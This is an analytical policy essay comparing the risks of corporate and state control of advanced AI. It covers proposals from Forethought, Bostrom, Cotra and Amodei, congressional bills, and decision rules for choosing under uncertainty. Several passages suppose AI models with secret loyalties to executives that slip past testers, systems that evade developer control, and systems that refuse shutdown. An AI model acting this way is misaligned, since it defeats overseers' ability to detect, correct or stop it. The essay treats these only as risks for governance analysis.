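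Frontier models cost so much to develop that several companies might not survive without help. Forethought replies that the market can support two if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. If revenue is $250 billion and training costs $100 billion, two companies could each take $125 billion and make a profit. This assumes that total revenue stays at $250 billion after the second company enters. If competition cut prices by a third and sales didn't grow, the two companies would split about $167 billion and both lose money.

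Competition also protects the government from depending on one company, as it did when the Pentagon replaced Anthropic in 2026. But it also meant the Pentagon could go to other companies for what Anthropic refused to provide. Having several companies therefore limits a government only if more than one of them would refuse an abusive order.

### More care or more checks

The best argument for having fewer projects is that it reduces the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of losing control of its systems, and one such failure would be a disaster. With four independent projects, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The true increase would probably be smaller, because AI companies use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together. But a race between projects could also raise each one's risk above 5%.

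Bostrom explains that a developer well ahead of its rivals can pause when its AI reaches a dangerous level and give its safety researchers time to work. If a less careful rival is only weeks behind, the pause may just let that rival take the lead.

Having more projects helps against an ambitious person for a similar reason. If four companies were equal, the head of one would face three others with AI good enough to detect and resist a takeover. Cotra sees a conflict here, because keeping several companies level would leave each less time for safety work. She also doubts that a government could keep them level with any precision.

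Forethought thinks the conflict is less severe than it looks. Competitors have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and regulation could slow them all down, for example by requiring a central body to approve the training of any model much more capable than the last. There could still be a race with China.

A bigger American lead over China would allow more caution. If the United States were 12 months ahead, it could spend nearly a year on testing and still finish first. Merging the American AI projects would pool their compute and might extend the lead to 18 months, but China might respond by merging its own, which could reduce the lead to 12 months again. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it would also find it politically harder to pause.

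A single project could also be more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would be a more tempting target.

Forethought's conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with its own goals below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates, and accepts that a higher risk could outweigh the danger from concentrated power. It is more confident that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

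### Bostrom's global shareholders

Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to keep AGI out of a single government's hands without leaving it to a few founders. One or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares. The host government can still block dangerous products or halt the development of more advanced models, but it promises not to nationalise the companies, impose special taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

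Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American state project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared a state project equally and everyone else had no share, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal but slightly less so.

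But shareholders can own most of a company without controlling it. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares that pay the same profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, with founders perhaps getting some of the 1,000-vote shares. If founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and the public held the rest with one vote each, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom says the numbers are only an illustration and that votes should ideally be widely spread too. But founders who already control their companies would have a strong reason to insist on a similar arrangement.

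Protecting the company from the government can also make it harder for the government to restrain the company. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres and trained models abroad so that no government could seize everything, and describes a remote switch that other countries could use to shut down American data centres. If nine countries took part, the data centres might keep running as long as at least four sent a regular coded message, so six would have to stop sending it to shut them down. These measures would make it harder for a president to take over the company. But the state's ability to seize data centres is also one of the main things that would stop a company from defying it, and a company with machines in five countries would be harder to subdue.

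Bostrom's distinction between regulating a company and owning it does help, because a government gains control of the company's AI if it seizes the company, but not if it only has the power to stop it. A president could still threaten to shut the company down unless it did him favours, so that power also needs limits.

Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether there should be one company or several. In the one-company version, the government might subsidise the chosen company, hold back its competitors and exempt it from competition law. That would deliberately create a corporate monopoly to avoid nationalisation. Bostrom hopes that the company and the government would each have a veto over the other, but earlier cases suggest that two powerful partners might cooperate instead.

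### Break-ups and open weights

Breaking up a dominant company is the most direct remedy for a monopoly. AI would make one part of a breakup easier, since a court could give every successor company a copy of the same model, which nobody could do with an oil refinery. The court would still have to divide the compute and the staff, and it would have to act quickly. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974 and the company split up in 1984, but an AI company might need only months to turn a lead into lasting control.

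A break-up gives the government no AI of its own, so it adds less to state power than nationalisation does. But a president who chose which companies to prosecute could spare his allies, and the smaller successors would find it harder to resist him. If the successors started with identical models, they would also be in a very close race.

Publishing model weights weakens both companies and governments, because neither can recall the copies. It also removes one way to slow AI down. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) warned that openness about capabilities could make the race so close that the winner would have no time for safety measures that caused delay.

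Open weights could also strengthen the state. If anyone could download a model capable of designing a deadly virus, frightened voters might accept surveillance of every laboratory and every large computer. Bullock and colleagues worry about the opposite result, in which the state can't cope and loses its authority. But a government that failed to prevent one attack might do a lot to prevent the next, so a state that was too weak could become too strong.

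### Licences and blocking powers

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compares frontier AI to aircraft and proposes regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain level of compute for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas. Amodei also wants protections against political favouritism.

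Those limits would make it harder for a president to punish a company for its politics. But a model that secretly served its company's chief executive might pass all four tests, because it would be under perfect control by the executive rather than the customer. Adding secret loyalties to the list would close this gap, though testers may be unable to find them.

Regulators can also rely too much on the companies they regulate. The FAA, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

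Licensing goes further than a power to block, because a company can't release a model until officials approve it. Licensing could reduce competition if only large companies could afford the required tests. Bostrom points out that a government could even create a monopoly by outlawing unlicensed projects and licensing only one company.

Presidents have also been tempted to use licences against critics. In September 1972, Richard Nixon told aides that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, challengers, some with ties to Nixon, tried to take over the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. The stations kept their licences, but the challenges were costly and the Post's shares fell sharply. An AI company that needed a licence for every new model would be much more exposed to such pressure than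 a newspaper with a few television stations.

### An international project

A project shared between countries could prevent any single company or government from controlling AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the expected benefit to two features: the project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and it would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

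The proposal draws on Intelsat, an organisation that several countries set up in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network. Members owned shares and voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the system and used it. The American member began with about 61% of the shares, and other countries gained influence later. An AI project could start the same way, because the United States would be unlikely to join without a large say. But if progress were very fast, the Americans might take permanent control before their share fell.

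Intelsat also never had a complete monopoly, since the Soviet Union and its allies built a competing network called Intersputnik. Bostrom argues that an international AI project would have the same problem unless every capable country agreed to stop its own work, which seems very unlikely at present. He also thinks a project with staff from many countries would struggle to prevent the theft of its models. If the project did achieve a monopoly, its safety would depend on its internal checks, because nobody outside could stop a country or a group of officials that captured it.

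### Checks on whoever is in charge

Cotra's two proposals are meant to limit what anyone can do with a powerful model, whoever owns it. One would require companies to train their AI to obey the law even when the company orders otherwise, and to have internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training it differently. If Halden's head ordered its models to sabotage pension systems, models trained this way would refuse.

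Requiring AI to obey the law would help much less against a leader who can change the law. In Hungary, law-abiding AI would have helped to enforce the constitution that Viktor Orbán's party wrote, and in China it would have to censor speech. Even in a healthy democracy, courts can take months to decide whether an order is legal, while a military system may have to respond in minutes.

AI that can refuse its owner's orders also brings back the danger of losing control of AI. If a faulty system can refuse to shut down, nobody may be able to correct it. Developers could make systems always obey shutdown orders, but a president could then shut down every system that refused an illegal order and replace it with one that obeyed. Preventing this would mean requiring officials to get someone else's consent before changing military AI.

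Cotra would also make companies sell any model that they use internally. This is meant to stop a company from keeping a much better system for itself, but the company could get around it by setting an absurd price or reserving most of its compute for its own copies. The rule would also conflict with safety testing, because a model that helps people write cyberattacks shouldn't be available to everyone. Limiting sales to approved customers would solve that, but if officials chose the customers, they could keep the model from a president's opponents.

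Forethought suggests a variation that limits the leader's advantage more precisely. The leading company would have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective compute (computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms) used for its best one. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, the rule limits the lead to 12 months of ordinary progress, compared with 30 months in the earlier example of a company that suddenly speeds up tenfold. At that faster pace, each model would go on sale about five weeks after the company trained it. Competitors would still need enough compute to run the models, and every sale would create another copy that could be stolen.

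All of these rules depend on somebody checking what companies do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors may not want to upset the clients who pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid huge debts.

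Government auditors wouldn't have that conflict of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier companies, so a government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a requirement to test models before release works only as well as the agency can keep up with new ones. But government testers may depend on the president, as PBS News's account of informal reporting to the White House suggests. If both kinds of auditor were used and sent their findings to the legislature as well as the regulator, a company or a president would have to influence more people to hide a problem.

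Legislatures and courts would need good AI of their own to use such reports. Amodei proposes that anyone facing a regulatory or legal case from the government should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case. This would help small companies and dissidents defend themselves, though a government could still run 10,000 copies of the model while the defendant could afford only one.

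For autonomous weapons, Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch", training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. He would also ban their domestic use. An off switch is one of the few safeguards that would still work after an army had replaced its soldiers with these weapons, but only if the president couldn't disconnect it. An enemy might also try to hack it during a war. Requiring several judges to act together would make the switch harder to misuse but slower to use in an emergency.

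Bullock and colleagues want to keep meaningful human oversight of automated government. This preserves some of the officials who might refuse an order, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to inspect a model. It also makes government slower, and this disadvantage grows as AI improves. A country that feared its rivals would be under pressure to remove those officials first from its armed forces, where their power to refuse matters most.

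### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues describe a common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have models evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones. They differ in how much more they let officials do:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Further powers and limits |
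|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act adds the least to the executive's power. The version that Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July required large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. To stop a model, officials would have to act against it. But a lack of binding standards doesn't always restrain a government, because officials have more freedom to decide what counts as dangerous when the law doesn't define it clearly.

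The MONITOR Act would give the executive the most control over releases. A president could hurt a company by having officials delay approval, unless the law set a deadline or let the company go to court. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would greatly increase the president's power compared with having no regulation, but could reduce it compared with the unwritten system behind the June export-control order if it gave judges clear rules to enforce.

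The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest inside the companies. Its on-site evaluators would be more likely to notice a secret model or an attempt to train AI to serve a chief executive, which audits at release and licences might both miss. They would also learn the companies' secrets, which a president who controlled the evaluators could use. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progress continues at twice its earlier pace, as METR found at Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the earlier pace.

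The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. This restrains companies without giving the president much more power, because victims can sue and judges decide the cases. The Institute for Security and Technology, assessing a different framework, thinks liability for severe harm would give a company's other duties consequences, but only if lawmakers turn the principle into a workable standard.

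All three proposals put the regulator in a department whose head the president can dismiss. The same powers would be safer with a regulator that also had to report to Congress and whose members the president couldn't easily remove.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would limit the government much more tightly. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*,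 calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. These narrow grounds would protect companies from a vindictive president, but they would also protect a company quietly preparing to defy the government.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state AI laws, while the three congressional proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. State laws matter here because the president doesn't control the officials who enforce them. If the Commerce Department ignored violations by a company that was friendly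 with the president, California could still enforce its own law.

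## How can the two be compared in one calculation?

Many safeguards against company rule also change the odds of totalitarian government. To judge such a safeguard, we need to put both outcomes on the same scale. The standard way is to calculate an expected loss for each:

expected loss = probability × harm per year × duration in years

We can compare the two outcomes by their expected loss, which is an outcome's probability times its harm per year times the number of years it would last. Harm per year is how much worse a year under the outcome would be than a year in the pluralistic order it replaced. Harm has no natural unit, so we can give a year of totalitarian government a harm of 1 and compare a year of corporate monopoly with that. If totalitarian government has a 15% chance of happening and would last 50 years, its expected loss is 0.15 × 1 × 50 = 7.5, which is as bad as 7.5 certain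 years of it.

### Two illustrations

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose company rule has an 8% chance of happening and state rule 15%, and that both would last equally long. Their expected losses are equal if a year of company rule does about 1.9 times as much harm as a year of state rule (15 ÷ 8). If the ratio is lower, state rule is the larger risk.

The value of a policy is the amount by which it reduces the total expected loss. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of company rule by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of state rule by 3. It helps if 4 × *c* is more than 3, which means company rule has to be more than three quarters as bad as state rule. The original chances of 8% for company rule and 15% for state rule don't affect this result. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should therefore see state rule as the larger risk and still support this policy,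 even though it makes state rule more likely.

The table compares this policy with a more modest one that cuts company rule by 2 points and state rule by 1.

| Harm of company rule (state rule = 1) | Expected loss, company against state | Gain from the −4/+3 policy | Gain from the −2/−1 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 against 15 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 against 15 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 against 15 | 5 | 5 |
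| 3 | 24 against 15 | 9 | 7 |

The modest policy helps in every row, and it is the better choice unless company rule is more than twice as bad as state rule. People who disagree about which outcome is worse could all support it.

Cost matters too. If the same money could cut the chance of company rule by half a percentage point or the chance of state rule by a tenth of a point, company rule would be the better target unless state rule was more than five times as bad. For similar reasons, 80,000 Hours rates problems by how neglected and solvable they are as well as by their scale.

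### Joint rule

A president who governs together with an AI company's leaders could count as either company rule or state rule. nonplus considers such an alliance one of the two most likely routes to extreme power concentration, so how we count it matters. Suppose the 8% and the 15% both include the same 3 points of joint rule. The total risk is then 20%, not 23%, made up of 5 points of company rule alone, 12 of state rule alone and 3 of joint rule.

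If we count joint rule only as company rule, the comparison is 8 for company rule against 12 for state rule, and company rule has to be 1.5 times as bad for the losses to match. If we count it only as state rule, the comparison is 5 against 15, and company rule has to be 3 times as bad. The danger is the same either way, so it is better to give joint rule its own line and its own estimate of harm.

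That estimate can decide whether a policy is worthwhile. Suppose the −4/+3 policy gives officials more power over companies, and some of them use it to ally with those companies, so that 2 of the 3 added points are joint rule. If joint rule is as bad as company rule, the policy helps when company rule is more than half as bad as state rule. If joint rule is as bad as state rule, company rule must again be more than three quarters as bad as state rule for the policy to help. If joint rule is 1.5 times as bad as state rule, because the company and the government no longer check each other, the policy helps only if company rule is worse than state rule.

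### How long would it last?

If we don't know how long a regime would last, we should use its average duration, and a small chance of lock-in can account for most of that average. Suppose either kind of rule would usually last 20 years, but company rule has a 5% chance of lasting 1,000 years and state rule has a 10% chance. Company rule would then last 69 years on average, and state rule 118. For the expected losses to match, company rule would have to be about 3.2 times as bad per year as state rule. For the −4/+3 policy to help, it would have to be about 1.3 times as bad.

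If lock-in lasted a million years instead, the usual 20 years would hardly affect the result. The comparison would depend almost entirely on the 5% and the 10%, which are among the hardest numbers to estimate.

Multiplying average harm by average duration can also mislead, because the cruellest regimes may not last the longest. If state rule is equally likely to be a brutal dictatorship that does 10 units of harm a year for 10 years or a milder one that does 1 unit a year for 100 years, the loss is 100 units either way. But the average harm is 5.5 units a year and the average duration is 55 years, which multiply to about 300. Calculating the loss for each kind of regime first and then averaging the losses is safer.

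### When one outcome turns into the other

Company rule could turn into state rule. Suppose state rule causes a loss of 1 per year and lasts 40 years, for a total of 40, while company rule is half as bad per year and lasts 10 years, for a total of 5. The −4/+3 policy would be a mistake on those figures. But if company rule has a 70% chance of turning into state rule, its expected loss is 5 + 0.7 × 40 = 33, and the policy now helps because 33 is more than three quarters of 40. To avoid double counting, the separate estimate for state rule must leave out cases that begin as company rule.

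Russia went through a milder version of this. In 1995 bankers lent money to a weak government and gained control of some of its best companies in return, which is how Khodorkovsky got Yukos. The bankers greatly influenced the government for several years, until Putin brought them under control and built a much stronger state.

The change can also go the other way, as in the Apex scenario or the cycle Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which companies turn wealth into political influence and influence into more wealth. If each outcome often leads to the other, their total losses will be fairly similar, and it matters less which comes first.

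### Harms today and harms later

The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power, argued in 2025 that corporate power over AI is already the problem. It calls the struggle over AI "a fight about power, not progress", and says talk of existential risk is often disconnected from people's material lives. It points to shops and employers that use personal data to set prices and wages, and to data centres that pollute the air and strain water supplies. It also criticises DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in the Trump administration, for using AI to help dismantle public services.

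We can include present harms in the calculation by giving them a probability of 100%. If today's corporate power does 2% as much harm per year as company rule would, then 20 years of it does as much harm as 0.4 years of company rule. An 8% chance of 20 years of company rule has an expected harm equal to 1.6 years of it, four times as much. The two would be equal if today's harm were 8% as bad as company rule. Another advantage of targeting present harms is that people can see whether their efforts are working. AI Now cites local campaigns in the Netherlands and Chile that led to pauses in building data centres.

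AI Now also objects that both optimists and pessimists treat AI as inevitable and the public as spectators, which it thinks discourages people from organising. Rose Hadshar, by contrast, told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if AI stopped improving now, she would worry only about moderate concentration, of a kind that has occurred before.

Pollution from a data centre in Memphis is harmful, but it is weak evidence about whether a company could overrule Congress. DOGE is more relevant to both concerns. AI Now warns that the head of an AI company could have used government data to benefit his own businesses. Someone who cares only about public services and someone who cares only about coups could both want to prevent that.

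People also disagree about how much distant harm should count, and further evidence about AI would not settle the disagreement. If we discount future harm by 1% a year, a regime that lasts a million years counts as only about 100 years of harm today, about the same as one that lasts a thousand years. The economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it is indefensible to care less about people's welfare just because it comes later. Without discounting, though, even a tiny chance of a million-year regime can outweigh every harm that people now suffer.

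### The worst case and the loss of self-government

Expected loss treats a certain loss of 10 as equal to a 10% chance of losing 100. Many people would disagree when the larger loss is a catastrophe. Suppose company rule always costs 10, while state rule costs 1 nine times out of ten and 91 the tenth time. Both average 10, but a cautious person might work harder to prevent state rule. An insurance company can ignore this difference because its losses average out over thousands of houses. That gives us little reason to ignore it, since humanity has only one future. But a cautious person wouldn't always work harder to prevent state rule, because the worst company founder might be as cruel as the worst dictator.

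People also disagree about whether losing self-government is bad in itself. 80,000 Hours mentions some philosophical views on which it is. The answer can change which policy is best. Suppose that, counting only poverty, fear and violence, company rule does 2 units of harm a year and state rule does 6. Company rule is then a third as bad, and the −4/+3 policy fails. If losing self-government adds 12 units to each, the totals are 14 and 18. Company rule is now 78% as bad, and the policy passes.

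It isn't obvious that both outcomes should get the same 12 units. Hadshar imagines a United States in which elections continue, but AI systems run by technology companies help the parties pick the candidates. Voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy. Unlike people under totalitarian rule, those voters could still legally vote the oligarchs' candidates out, but they might never realise they had a reason to. People who already live in an autocracy would also have less self-government to lose under either outcome.

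### Are the probabilities worth using?

Decision theorists separate risk, where we know the probabilities, from situations where we don't. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that standard expected utility theory applies only to well-defined problems. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its best-known form, thought it "ridiculous" to use it for ill-defined ones. Predicting the future of political power under AI is an extremely ill-defined problem.

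Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They call forecasts of human extinction "pseudo-quantification", because a number can make speculation look like measurement. The same criticism could apply to the 8% and 15% if anyone took them for more than illustrations. But doubts about the numbers don't justify doing nothing, since doing nothing also relies on an assumption about how likely the danger is.

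One remedy is to report how much evidence lies behind a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is for an outcome, how strong it is against, and how much is simply unknown. Suppose two experts both put company rule at 8%:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| Second expert | 2% | 23% | 75% |

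The second expert gets 8% by considering only the known part, since 2 ÷ (2 + 23) = 8%. Lohn calls the evidence for an outcome its Belief, and everything except the evidence against it its Plausibility. Company rule has a Plausibility of 8% for the first expert and 77% for the second. The second expert has much more reason to pay for research before making an irreversible choice. These figures are still personal judgements, and they don't determine which policy a government should choose.

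### Rules for choosing without reliable probabilities

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines rules for making decisions under deep uncertainty, where we can at best list what might happen but can't say how likely each possibility is. The following table gives invented losses for three policies in three possible futures.

| Policy | Companies are the main threat | The state is the main threat | No serious threat |
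|---|---|---|---|
| One national AI project | 15 | 90 | 20 |
| Checks on companies and government | 40 | 65 | 5 |
| Halt to frontier AI | 55 | 55 | 50 |

A government could choose the policy with the least bad worst case, a rule called maximin. It would then choose the halt, whose worst loss is 55, even though the halt does badly when there is no threat. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on climate economics, warns that this rule is often too conservative.

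Another rule, minimax regret, favours the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is how much more it loses than the best policy for the future that arrives. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies this way to answer the question "what happens if we are wrong?" In the table, the national project's largest regret is 35, because it loses 90 in a future where the halt would lose 55. The halt's largest regret is 45 and the checks' is 25, so this rule favours the checks.

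But regret depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a proposal to abolish the army and police, which would lose 5 if the state were the main threat and 100 otherwise. Nobody would choose it, but it raises the checks' largest regret to 60 and the halt's to 50. The halt now ranks first, even though neither policy has changed.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the policy that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. If a loss of up to 65 is good enough, the checks and the halt both pass in all three futures. If the limit is 60, only the halt does. Mogensen and Thorstad note that a leading version of this approach leaves decision-makers to choose the limit themselves. They also point out that we can't check the approach against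 its record on long-term policy, because the long-run results aren't known yet.

A further rule is to keep options open. Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 1972:

flexibility = acceptable outcomes still reachable ÷ all acceptable outcomes

If there are 12 acceptable ways to govern AI in the long run, and nationalisation leaves 3 of them reachable, it scores 25%. A temporary law that leaves 9 reachable scores 75%. The measure suits a problem in which some mistakes might be permanent. But as Mogensen and Thorstad explain, using it is equivalent to assuming that all outcomes are equally likely and all acceptable ones equally good. It therefore reintroduces probabilities implicitly. Waiting can also close options, for example if a company uses the delay to gain a lead that no government can reverse.

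The philosopher John Broome would still calculate expected value, using our best guesses for the probabilities. If we assign a 60% probability to companies being the main threat, 15% to the state, and 25% to neither, the national project has the lowest expected loss, at 27.5 compared with 35 for the checks. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the best policy under one guess may be disastrous under another that the evidence also allows. If we swap the 60% and the 15%, the expected loss rises to about 61 for the national project but only to about 46 for the checks.

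A cautious government could find each policy's worst figure under the two guesses and choose the policy whose worst figure is lower, which would again be the checks. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such a rule gives too much weight to the most extreme guess. Adding a hundred moderate guesses could leave the result unchanged.

Hadshar's priorities resemble robust satisficing. She prefers measures that help in many scenarios, such as public AI tools for checking facts and access to frontier AI for courts, legislatures and journalists. Narrower measures, such as audits for secret loyalties, might only move the danger from one group to another. She is unsure about this ranking because researchers have barely mapped the field. A broad measure can also be too weak to be worth choosing. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a measure that cuts each risk by a tenth of a point achieves a fifth as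 much as the −4/+3 policy.
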